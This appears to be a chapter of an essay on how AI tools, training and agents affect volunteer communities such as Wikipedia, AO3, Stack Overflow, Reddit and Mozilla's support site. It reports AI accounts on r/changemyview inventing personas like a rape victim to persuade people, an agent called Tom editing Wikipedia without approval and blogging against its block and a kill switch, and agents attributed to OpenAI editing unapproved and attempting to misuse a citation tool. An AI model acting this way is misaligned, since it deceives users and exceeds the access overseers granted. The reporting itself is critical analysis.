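That dealt with the immediate danger but left the decision with the company. Moderators could remove a comment recommending kratom, but not the same advice when Reddit's software displayed it on the same page. Their agreement seems more necessary here than for the separate Reddit Answers search page, because readers may reasonably assume that a medical subreddit's moderators have some control over what appears in the subreddit.

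Mozilla's case is the most severe because its software replaced volunteers' work. On 22 October 2025, Mozilla introduced a translation program, sumobot, to the Japanese version of its support site, where volunteers had translated the help articles. The volunteers' leader, known as marsf, resigned on 4 November after more than 20 years of contributing and announced the end of the Japanese support community.

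According to Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla’s Japanese SUMO Community*, marsf complained that the program ignored the Japanese translation guidelines and overwrote more than 300 articles on the live site, replacing wording the community had approved. marsf also complained that Mozilla had not consulted the volunteers or given them any control over the program. According to marsf, the program approved its own translations of updated articles after 72 hours, which left too little time to train new translators on them. In the resignation statement, marsf forbade anyone to train the program or any other AI on marsf's own translations.

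This is mostly one person's account, and machine translation may well have kept some articles more up to date than a small group of volunteers could. In the forum post *Community call* (2025), Mozilla staff invited volunteers to a meeting about localisation that November, where the responsible team and its lead would take questions. But by then the program had overwritten the articles and the volunteers' leader had left. Volunteers could ask for an explanation or a change, but they could not switch the program off.

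### When consultation amounts to consent

A host that consults volunteers listens to them but can still launch a feature they reject, which it could not do if it needed their consent. The simplest way to tell whether a host is seeking consent is to ask, before the launch, whether a "no" could prevent it. By that test, none of the four hosts sought consent for these features.

The editors had no right to stop the Foundation's trial either, though their refusal did stop it. They had to rely on persuasion, threats to leave and the possibility of sabotage. Some administrators can change the code that controls the site's appearance, and editors discussed changing it to hide the summaries, though one warned that this would be "a major escalation". German Wikipedia's editors had tried something similar with a new image viewer in 2014, and the Foundation responded by creating "superprotect", a lock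 that kept even administrators from editing the code.

The Foundation deserves credit for listening, but it could still revive the project without the editors' agreement. Its promise of "editor involvement" would not necessarily prevent this, because correcting the summaries would also count as involvement. Earlier notice would not be enough either. One editor wanted the Foundation to tell the community about new projects "early and often", but CMD thought this was too weak, because the Foundation should have noticed the faults in its own sample long before it had anything to announce.

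Requiring volunteers' consent for every change to a website would be unreasonable, because they would have to vote on hundreds of small interface changes, and a few hundred regulars could block improvements for millions of readers. The case for requiring consent is strongest when a feature replaces volunteers' work, as Mozilla's did, or publishes claims in the community's name that volunteers will have to check, as the Foundation's would have. The case is weaker for a separate, clearly labelled chatbot that doesn't alter anyone's posts, although the people who wrote its source material may have other objections.

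Requiring the volunteers' consent need not have ruled out a trial of the summaries. Femke suggested that editors approve each one before any reader saw it, which in practice would have limited the feature to important technical articles. Volunteers could hardly have checked all 5,341 summaries, but a few hundred might have been enough to find out whether readers wanted them.

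## Does publishing online imply consent to AI training?

A programmer who answered a question on Stack Overflow in 2012 knew that strangers would read the answer and copy the code, but could hardly have known that AI developers would train a chatbot on it, or that later programmers would ask the chatbot instead. AI developers have trained models on text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, Reddit and AO3, and they asked almost none of the authors first. Whether they needed to ask depends partly on what the authors had already agreed to.

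### What authors agreed to

The argument that contributors consented to AI training starts with the fact that they published their work. Writers have always learned from other people's writing without permission, and an author who publishes a story can't choose who learns from it. Contributors to Wikipedia and Stack Exchange also accepted an open licence, and Reddit's users gave the company a licence it could pass on. On this view, people who object to AI training regret an agreement they had already made.

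The opposing argument is based on what authors thought they were doing when they posted. Few people posting in 2012 expected chatbots that would compete with them. Stack Exchange contributors expected credit in return for their work. Fan writers saw their stories as gifts to other fans. Rebecca Tushnet, one of the OTW's founders, said in Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* that fans had needed "a non-commercial space".

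A gardener leaves spare tomatoes by the gate with a sign saying "Help yourself". The sign allows a restaurant to send a van every morning and take them all, but the gardener can reasonably say that it was meant for the neighbours. Copying a story for AI training differs in that it leaves the original in place, but the author may still lose readers, credit or control.

Making a work public meets few of the conditions of consent. It shows that the author was willing to have the work read, not that they agreed to its use in training. Accepting terms of service seems closer to consent, but few people read the terms, and older ones often did not mention AI. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of websites that supply AI training data, categorized terms that restrict scraping separately from terms that restrict AI, because a site may forbid one without mentioning the other.

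An open licence is much stronger evidence of consent, because it exists to permit uses the author has not thought of. Medical researchers rely on a similar idea, called broad consent, when patients donate tissue for studies not yet planned. Patients can knowingly agree to that. But tissue banks usually have a committee review each study and let donors withdraw from future research. CC BY-SA offers neither protection, so an author depends entirely on reusers meeting its conditions.

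### The Omegaverse test

Fan writers on AO3 never gave an open licence, and many of them learned about AI training through an erotic subgenre. Stories set in the "Omegaverse" sort people into types such as alphas and omegas, who have wolf-like mating habits described in the genre's own vocabulary. *Fan Fiction Writers Secure Accounts Due to AI Concerns* (GPT Newsroom, 2023) reports that in 2022 a fan noticed that Sudowrite, a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, reproduced these conventions well. The discovery reached the wider press in 2023. The Mary Sue quoted Rose Eveleth of *WIRED*, who thought the genre was an ideal test for scraping because its terms appear "within fan fiction and nowhere else".

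That is a slight exaggeration, since some Omegaverse novels have been published too. The test was good evidence that GPT-3 had learned from fan fiction, but it could not show which site the stories came from. The OTW removed most of the doubt by confirming that Common Crawl's data included AO3.

Besides asking Common Crawl to stop, the OTW limited how quickly visitors could download pages. It did not try to block all scraping, because search engines, academic researchers and fans making backups use similar techniques. It suggested that worried writers restrict their stories to readers with an AO3 account.

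Websites usually ask scrapers to stay away through robots.txt, a public file that lists which programs may visit which pages. A program can ignore the file, and a site may add a rule too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of links and captions for training image models, drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet about 353,000 of these files had rules addressed to its program. The sites probably added those rules after Common Crawl had visited, according to the paper. Anyone who downloads CommonPool still gets the links and can use them to scrape those sites with a program that the rules do not name.

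Many fans wanted the OTW to go further and call AI training theft. They were especially angry with Betsy Rosenblatt, the law professor who chaired its legal committee and had spoken warmly in an interview about AI learning from fan fiction. Some commenters demanded Rosenblatt's resignation. Part of the quarrel was about fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. One commenter on the OTW statement defended Rosenblatt by pointing out that fair use is "a legal position, not a moral one". That seems right, and it applies equally to AI developers. Winning a fair use case would show that a developer did not need the writers' consent, but not that they had given it.

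The OTW also has to be careful because fan fiction relies on fair use. Fan writers borrow characters and settings without asking, and Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* cites a commenter who thought AI developers were doing much the same thing. The two are not equivalent, because fan writers usually name their source and charge nothing, and they own the copyright in whatever they add. But a court that narrowed fair use to stop AI developers might also make fan fiction easier to suppress. The OTW therefore has good reason to ask for an opt-out from training without arguing that all unauthorised copying is wrong.

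### 12.6 million stories on Hugging Face

In 2025 AO3's writers had a much more visible target, a dataset made by a user called nyuuzyou, who had gone through AO3's work numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and saved every story that a visitor could open without an account. The dataset contained the stories' full text, tags and authors' usernames. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* gives its size as about 12.6 million works, which was most of the roughly 15 million AO3 hosted that year. In *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, nyuuzyou announced it on Hugging Face as "the most expensive dataset I've created so far".

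PaperDemon, a smaller art and writing site, broke the news on 15 April, according to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*. Nyuuzyou had scraped seven sites, and the sites responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This American law lets copyright owners ask a website to remove material somebody else has posted. By 23 April, Hugging Face had disabled or deleted all the datasets.

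Nyuuzyou filed a counter-notice disputing the takedown. AO3's *DMCA Policy* explains that filing one signals a willingness to defend the use in court. Under Hugging Face's rules, the claimant then has 14 US business days to start legal action, after which Hugging Face may restore the material if the claimant has not done so, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. A week later, nyuuzyou had heard nothing. Mizrach (2025) described the takedown as temporary in *Ellipsus Digest*, but in November 2025 the dataset's page still displayed the message "Access to this dataset has been disabled".

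Another Hugging Face user, hikitoxin, argued that the OTW had no right to send the notice because it did not own the stories. This argument has some merit. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* explains that anyone who sends a DMCA notice must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or have legal authority to act for the owner. AO3 takes only a nonexclusive licence, so authors can publish their stories elsewhere, and it promises never to sell them. This limited licence protects writers from AO3, but it also makes it harder for AO3 to act on their behalf. Writers could send notices about their own stories, and some did. Hikitoxin accepted that they could, but thought the dataset was fair use.

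The takedown did not remove every copy of the stories. The dataset's page recorded 2,244 downloads in a month, and nyuuzyou had put copies on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and on a personal site in Russia. ModelScope's copy disappeared within hours, but the Russian one stayed up. Some fans proposed reporting the copies to the Chinese and Russian authorities for their LGBTQ and sexual content, which would have meant asking censors to act against fan fiction.

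The dataset also had defenders. A user called Kalomaze compared the protests to attacking a local clinic out of anger at big drug companies. The large AI developers had taken far more text without revealing their sources, whereas this dataset was public and mostly useful to smaller researchers. But a writer who has refused one use of a story has no duty to allow it for less powerful people, even though openness made the dataset easier to attack and punishing only those who disclose their sources encourages secrecy. Fanlore also quotes a reply by an AO3 writer, RaraeAves, who argued that people who called the scraping "pro-information" treated stories as something to collect and ignored the person who had chosen to share them.

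### The cost of locking a story

Because nyuuzyou had collected only public stories, many writers restricted theirs to logged-in users. Fanlore's *Restricted Work* explains that logged-out readers cannot open restricted stories or find them through AO3's search. Writers had been restricting stories since the first scare. GPT Newsroom, which rewrites other outlets' news, reported that about 966,000 of 11.7 million works (8%) were restricted in October 2023. It added that new and lesser-known writers suffered most from losing guest readers. More than 40,000 people were then waiting for an invitation to open an account, some for over a week.

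Writers could refuse training only by locking their stories, which lost them part of their audience, and somebody with an account could still scrape the locked stories. Refusing consent shouldn't require a writer to give up readers. A small petition, *Make AO3 Hire Coders to Prevent AI Scraping of Stories*, rejected the idea that scraping was "the price for posting our content online". An unlocked story is poor evidence that its writer agrees to training, since the writer may just want readers.

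*FicSim* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can ask authors for consent. The researchers built a dataset of long fan fiction from AO3 to test how well language models judge whether stories are alike. AO3's rules allowed academics to collect data about stories, but the researchers still wrote to each author. They explained the project, offered a consent form and let authors withdraw at any time. After talking to members of fan communities, they also promised not to train models on the stories, and they require anyone who uses the dataset to promise the same. This process meets all four conditions of consent unusually well. Writing to each author would take far too long for a dataset of 12.6 million works, but a setting on AO3's posting page could ask new authors with almost no effort.

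Another group of researchers compromised by publishing links to AO3 stories without the text. According to the description of *Dataset for paper "Sameness entices, but novelty enchants in fanfiction online"* (2025), they did this because AO3's authors keep all rights to their stories. The researchers did not ask permission, but an author can still withdraw a story by deleting or locking it, after which the link stops working for anyone without access.

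### Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI

In May 2024 Stack Exchange, Inc. announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI would pay for a continuous feed of Stack Overflow's public posts, which it could use to train its models, and ChatGPT would credit Stack Overflow when it drew on them. Stack Exchange would use OpenAI's models in its own products. It had announced a similar deal with Google earlier that year.

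Some contributors tried to take their work back by deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish, and some changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. Moderators restored the posts, and *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reported that the site banned people for deleting their answers. It also described users as outraged by the company's "rapid flip-flop" on generative AI. The phrase is misleading, because Stack Overflow still did not allow members to post AI-written answers. But it is easy to see why contributors were annoyed that the company kept this rule while selling their own answers to OpenAI.

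There was a good reason to restore the answers, since gibberish doesn't help a programmer looking for a solution. Defacing them made contributors' anger visible but was a poor way to keep their work from OpenAI, because Stack Overflow keeps earlier versions of posts and developers had been able to download the whole archive for years.

*Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Galway, examined how Stack Overflow contributors reacted to AI from April 2023 to July 2025, concentrating on four official posts. The OpenAI announcement had the lowest net score, at −1,065, followed by the Google one at −459. Users need 125 reputation points to vote a post down but only 15 to vote it up, so more people could upvote the announcements than downvote them.

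The researchers then read 81 of the 328 replies and related questions. Reactions were 98% negative where people discussed credit, 99% where they discussed payment, and 84% where they discussed control over their own work. One contributor complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free". Another wanted a "veto vote" on the Google partnership.

These percentages exaggerate how united contributors were. People who mention payment in response to an announcement like this are usually complaining, and Scholtz and colleagues left out neutral reactions. They read only posts by people with more than 1,000 reputation points, about 9% of active users, and acknowledge that their findings cannot be generalized to the whole site. The study is better evidence of what committed contributors objected to than of how many objected. Credit and payment angered them at least as much as the training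 itself, which suggests that some would have accepted a different deal.

### What CC BY-SA requires

Stack Exchange's contributors, like Wikipedia's editors, cannot withdraw text they have released under CC BY-SA. They can only stop distributing it themselves and ask reusers to remove their name. Contributors who defaced their answers were therefore trying to use a right they had given up, probably without thinking about it, when they posted.

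Contributors who published under CC BY-SA kept the right to be credited. Anyone who shares their work must name the author, link to the licence and note any changes, in whatever way is reasonable for the medium. A chatbot that looks up a Stack Overflow answer and quotes it can easily do this by showing the author's name and a link. Crediting only "Stack Overflow" may not be enough, because the licence requires credit to the author.

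Credit is much harder to give when a model has learned from millions of posts and writes a new answer without looking any of them up. Usually nobody can tell which authors contributed to a particular line of code. It is also unclear whether the licence requires credit in this case, because the requirement applies when somebody shares the work or an adaptation of it, and lawyers disagree about whether a trained model is an adaptation. If it is, the developer might have to release the model under CC BY-SA, which requires adaptations to carry the same terms.

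The licence also does not restrict fair use, so people can ignore its conditions wherever the law already lets them copy. A developer who says that training is fair use is therefore not relying on contributors' permission, while one who does rely on it has to accept its conditions. It is inconsistent to cite the licence as proof of consent and fair use as a reason for not giving credit.

### Who gets the money at Reddit and Wikimedia

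Wu and colleagues note that the success of generative AI gave platforms such as Reddit a reason to restrict access to their content so they could sell it. In the February 2024 prospectus for its share sale, Reddit valued its first data licences at $203 million in total over two to three years. Google was one of the buyers, and OpenAI signed its own agreement that May. The money goes to the company. Reddit offered shares to some users and moderators, but they had to buy them at the offering price.

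Reddit made these deals under the licence in its user agreement, without asking users whether they wanted them. A later version of the agreement states that the licence covers training AI models, so people who joined after that could at least have known. Someone who posted about a divorce in 2011 had no such notice, and probably thought of the post as advice for one stranger. Reddit requires its licensees to respect users' deletions, which lets people partly withdraw, but deleting a post from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

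The Wikimedia Foundation also takes money from AI developers, but it charges for delivering the articles, which remain free to everyone. Its service, Wikimedia Enterprise, opened in 2021 and gives large companies a fast, reliable feed of articles in a convenient format. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers. The income supports the Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, and editors receive none of it. The Foundation discussed the service with editors before it opened but did not need their consent, because the open licence already allowed companies to use their work.

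The Foundation's main argument for charging is that scraping is expensive. In April 2025 it reported that the total bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want the same popular articles, so the Foundation keeps copies in data centres near those readers. Bots that crawl the site request everything, including obscure pages that the central servers have to supply each time.

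A reader who thinks that Wikipedia's text is free to use can still object to heavy scraping, because a licence to copy an article does not entitle anyone to unlimited use of the servers. Paying for Wikimedia Enterprise addresses the server costs, but it does not by itself ensure that a chatbot credits Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation has separately asked AI developers to do.

### What copyright law allows

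Under copyright law, publishing a work does not mean consenting to every use of it, but the law sometimes lets developers train on it without consent. The main U.S. guidance from June 2025 comes from two federal trial judges in San Francisco. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works.

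Other courts do not have to follow either ruling, and neither case was about stories that authors had posted free on a website. Fan writers would also find it hard to sue, because American authors generally have to register a work with the US Copyright Office first, and very few people register fan fiction.

European Union law comes closer to the opt-out the OTW wanted. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved the right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice. An owner's silence therefore counts as permission. This is workable for a large publisher but open to the objection fans raised against the OTW's proposal.

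### Why the same answer does not fit every site

The communities differ in which rights they gave away and in what they object to. Nyuuzyou's dataset named the author of every story, and nobody was using it to pay the OTW, but fan writers were still furious. They objected to the use itself, and neither credit nor a share of the profits would have satisfied most of them. They had also never granted an open licence that could settle the matter. Publication on AO3 is not good evidence of consent to training, and a developer who wants that consent should ask for it.

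Many Stack Exchange contributors wanted others to reuse their work, as their protests over the data dump showed. Their permission covers much AI use, provided developers give the credit it requires. Contributors can also reasonably expect a host that earns money from their answers to consult them about the terms, even if the licence does not require this.

Wikipedia's editors gave the same permission, but the sale is easier to defend because a nonprofit receives the money and the articles stay free. Reddit has the clearest contractual right to sell, but its claim to its users' consent is perhaps the weakest, because its licence gave the company broad powers without telling earlier users that these included selling their posts for AI training. Reddit could ask them now by offering a setting that keeps their old posts out of future training deals without making them delete anything.

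## AI experiments and agents that entered without asking

An AI account that posts on a site takes part in its discussions, whereas copying the site's archive leaves them unchanged. Other members usually assume they are dealing with a person. In the following cases, nobody asked the volunteers first. Researchers at the University of Zurich put AI accounts on Reddit in late 2024. In 2026, a technology executive's AI agent wrote Wikipedia articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation found edits on its sites that it attributed to OpenAI's agents.

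### The experiment on r/changemyview

People use the subreddit r/changemyview, or CMV, to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of arguments on the forum, explains that a poster awards a "delta" to a commenter who changes the poster's mind. Deltas are useful to researchers because they publicly record who persuaded whom.

Reddit's Change My View (CMV) forum had about 3.8 million members in 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes its extensive rules for keeping members' arguments civil, which also forbid bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments. The ban matters more on CMV than on most forums because posters are offering to reconsider a belief and may give a lot of weight to a stranger's account of their own life. If a program made up the stranger,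 that account is a false reason to reconsider.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. According to Ho (2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users. The researchers continued with the other 13, and the experiment produced about 1,700 comments in total. LLMs wrote every comment, and the researchers read each one to check that it was not harmful.

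The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of reply, which were randomly assigned to posts. For generic replies, the LLM received only the post. For personalised ones, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

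Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. *META*, the CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement to members, listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment described, in the first person, being 15 when a 22-year-old woman "targeted me and several other kids".

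*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, notes that the researchers also instructed at least some of the AI agents to disregard ethical implications. In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers told the LLM to assume that the users had given informed consent, although none of the users knew about the study.

### How persuasive were the comments?

The draft reports that posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the model trained on past comments. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%. PC Gamer and other outlets therefore reported that AI was three to six times more persuasive than people.

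The comparison with people is weak because the researchers did not have people answer the same posts under the same conditions. The 3% comes from CMV's ordinary traffic, which includes jokes, one-line replies and comments that arrive after the original poster has logged off. The draft partly deals with this by looking separately at the forum's most successful commenters, and the personalised replies still did better than about 98% of them. But most of those commenters could presumably draw only on experiences they had had, while an AI account could claim to be a rape survivor in one thread and a trauma counsellor in the next, which gave it an advantage that had little to do with reasoning.

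The researchers also left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which reduced their sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, leaving those posts out would have raised the success rate. A delta is an imperfect measure of persuasion, since someone may award one out of politeness or return to their old opinion a week later.

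The moderators objected on different grounds, doubting that the findings were sound because the study used several LLMs for separate jobs. Using several models makes it harder to tell which part of the system persuaded people, but it does not cast much doubt on the overall rate.

The comparison between the three kinds of reply is more reliable, because the researchers assigned them to posts at random. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts was the most intrusive part of the study, but it raised the success rate by only one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample this size.

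### Would asking have ruined the study?

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised, but argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. In their draft, they warn that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. Propagandists would not ask permission, so an experiment on people who know about it might be a poor test of the real danger.

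This is a good argument against labelling each comment as AI, but it doesn't explain why the researchers failed to ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret. With the moderators' agreement, the researchers could have posted a notice that some commenters over the next few months might be programs, and let anyone opt out. Members might have been a little more suspicious in arguments, but the study could still have gone ahead.

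The moderators wrote that they would have refused, so the researchers' real difficulty was getting permission. Researchers do sometimes deceive people who would refuse, for example by sending employers fake job applications to test for discrimination. Those employers may be breaking the law, and there are few other ways to catch them. CMV's members had done nothing that called for an investigation and were simply convenient to study.

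The moderators thought the researchers could have answered the same questions without deceiving anyone. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. Such a test can measure how convincing a reader finds an argument, but not whether someone with a stake in it changes their mind. The researchers were therefore right that a gap existed, but it was too small to justify inventing a rape victim.

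They also argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. Anyone who had an unusually moving exchange on CMV that winter now has reason to wonder whether it was with an AI. Undisclosed AI also makes the forum less useful for research. *I understand your perspective* uses discussions from before 2016 and stresses that no LLM could have written them. Researchers who use CMV discussions from early 2025 can't be certain of that.

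### What the university and Reddit did

The moderators complained to the University of Zurich before they told their members. They wanted an apology and an internal review, and they asked the university to advise against publication and to make researchers get moderators' explicit permission in future. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and the moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

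The commission replied that it had investigated and had formally warned the principal investigator. It promised stricter scrutiny, including "coordination with communities prior to experimental studies". But it considered the risks minimal and the insights important, so it thought suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. It also said it had no legal power to do so. The university later said that the commission had advised the researchers in advance to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding.

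The moderators published their announcement on 26 April 2025. Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Lee told users that Reddit was making formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had worked.

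Weeks earlier, the moderators had asked the university to withhold the paper, and it had refused. It is impossible to know whether bad publicity or Reddit's lawyers changed the outcome, but the moderators' rule alone had little effect on the university. Reddit and its volunteers wanted the same thing on this occasion, though Reddit also had commercial reasons to object, since it sells its users' posts to AI developers as human conversation.

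### TomWikiAssist

An AI agent called Tom began editing English Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist around the first week of March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent researched and wrote articles by itself, including ones on Long Bets, a project for public wagers about the future, and the AI safety topics constitutional AI and scalable oversight.

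A volunteer editor, SecretSpectre, noticed the articles and asked the account about them. According to ForkLog, the account immediately answered that it was an AI. SecretSpectre alerted other editors, and Lebleu, the co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot.

The agent broke a rule that is not specifically about LLMs and is much older than the guideline against AI-written articles, which editors adopted on 20 March. Some reports give the impression that the agent broke the newer guideline, but the block seems to have come before its adoption, since The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* had already described the block by 19 March.

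Editors have long let programs, called bots, edit Wikipedia if the community approves them in advance. A bot's operator describes its task on a public page, and a group of experienced volunteers decides whether the task is useful and has support. They usually order a short trial and check the results. An approved bot gets its own labelled account, and its operator is responsible for its mistakes. Bots approved this way remove vandalism and repair thousands of broken links.

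This procedure doesn't suit an agent like Tom well. Volunteers can approve a bot that repairs links because they know what it will do, but Tom chose its own subjects. If Jacobs had asked to run a program that would write about whatever it selected, the volunteers would very probably have refused. Jimmy Wales similarly suggested in *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could alert editors to news they might otherwise miss but should not edit directly, "because you can't really trust it enough".

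The agent filed a conduct complaint against editors and published several blog posts about the block. In one, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it objected to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its subjects, and stressed that its edits cited verifiable sources. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, in other posts the agent accused editors of "uncivil behavior" and described a failed attempt to stop it with a kill switch meant for Anthropic's Claude.

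News reports summarized these complaints as an allegation of discrimination. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reported that Jacobs acknowledged he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the ban, so the posts are poor evidence that it had a grievance of its own. Jacobs called the block an "overreaction".

The posts still make a fair point, because Wikipedia is supposed to judge an edit by its sources and not by who made it, and the articles may have been good. But the bot rule applies to good bots too, because volunteers need to know in advance that somebody will answer for the errors. The rule also did not silence anybody, since Jacobs could have applied for approval or argued for a different rule, like anyone else.

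Tom was easier to deal with than the accounts on CMV. Its username hinted that it was an AI, and it said so when an editor asked. "We got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open," Lebleu said.

### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia sites

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found activity on its sites by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. It had looked for such activity because of recent reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems or misused their websites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement at length.

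The agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without seeking the approval that bots need. Almost all the edits were in "sandboxes", pages where people practise editing, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few edits changed the settings of a tool for creating citations. The Foundation called these "potentially malicious" because it thought the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch material from other websites. The agents also tried, but failed, to misuse a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts for volunteers.

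The agents also made millions of requests and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, or had used its sites to coordinate with each other.

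OpenAI thanked the Foundation for its "detailed findings" and said the two organisations were analysing the activity together, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). That response neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were OpenAI's. The Foundation was careful to say "believe" when it linked them to OpenAI, and mentioned how hard it had been to work out who was responsible.

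The direct damage seems to have been small, and far less than on CMV, where people had confided in accounts that were lying to them. The delay was more serious, because the outage happened in May and the public learned of a possible cause only in October, after the Foundation had investigated at its own expense. OpenAI had been slow to disclose a similar case. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

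The Zurich researchers and Jacobs each decided to send an AI system into a community, so each could have asked first. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI decided that its agents should edit Wikimedia's wikis, and the company has said that they behaved "unpredictably". A duty to ask permission is of little use when developers do not know where their agents will go. Those developers have to keep their agents away from sites where they have no reason to be, and tell the site's host promptly when they fail to do so.

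The Foundation made a more modest demand, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*, that AI systems operate in a way that nonprofit website owners "can easily identify", so that the owners can choose how to deal with them. It said that volunteer editors and its own security staff otherwise have to find and undo whatever the agents do. In an interview with *Politico* on the day of the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people should accept some harm in return for what AI offers. Altman was talking about AI in general, and many people would agree with him, but the volunteers who clean up after an agent were never given that choice.

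### Accounts that nobody recognises

A rule against AI accounts assumes that members, or at least moderators, can tell which accounts are AI. On CMV they could not. The researchers report in their draft that no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. This may be the study's most useful finding, but CMV's Rule 3 makes it less conclusive. The rule restricts members from accusing each other of bad faith, and the moderators had to explain in their announcement that people could discuss the fake accounts without breaking it. Some members may have suspected AI without saying so.

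Reddit's systems did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts though no one at the company knew about the experiment. A host can see things that volunteers cannot, such as whether several accounts connect from the same place. The Foundation likewise relied on a staff investigation to trace OpenAI's agents. So even a community that makes its own rules about AI depends on its host to enforce them against anyone who hides.

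Volunteers' own methods, such as Wikipedia's list of chatbot phrases and its warning about pasted text, are designed to catch careless people. They can miss an agent that edits through its own software, because the agent may never paste anything and its operator can tell it to avoid the listed phrases.

Hosts could check that every account belongs to a person. In May 2025, shortly after the experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would work with outside services to verify that users were human without learning their names. This would make it harder to run 34 accounts at once, but it would not stop a verified person from handing an account to an agent. Many people would also be reluctant to prove anything about themselves to a site where they discuss their divorce or write erotic fiction.

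Rules that volunteers cannot enforce still have some value, because they affect people with a reputation to lose. CMV's rule gave the moderators a clear basis for their complaint, and the university promised to coordinate with communities in future. Wikipedia's bot rule let an administrator block Tom as soon as it disclosed that it was an AI agent, without debating the quality of its articles. Neither rule would have affected an anonymous propagandist.

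The bot procedure is a reasonable model for outsiders willing to follow rules. They say who they are, describe what the program will do, accept a trial, and stop if the volunteers say no. An experiment on people requires more. CMV's moderators could have let the researchers in, but they could not have consented on behalf of 3.8 million members to having a program guess their ethnicity. The researchers who built a dataset from AO3 stories wrote to every author first. Researchers running a persuasion study could recruit participants the same way, tell them that some of their opponents over the following months may be programs, and explain afterwards which ones were.

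## Who speaks for the community?

Ellia Lebleu, who proposed English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline against AI-written article text, hoped it would become a "grassroots movement of users" deciding whether they wanted AI in their communities, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*. On English Wikipedia, 44 editors supported the guideline and 2 opposed it. (Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the count as 40 to 2.) *Wikipedia, de los bots a la IA. Una historia de colaboración sociotécnica* (Zanotti, 2025) reports about 124,000 active users on the English edition in March 2024, so roughly one in 2,700 took part, a much smaller share than the 0.3% who voted in Facebook's 2009 ballot.

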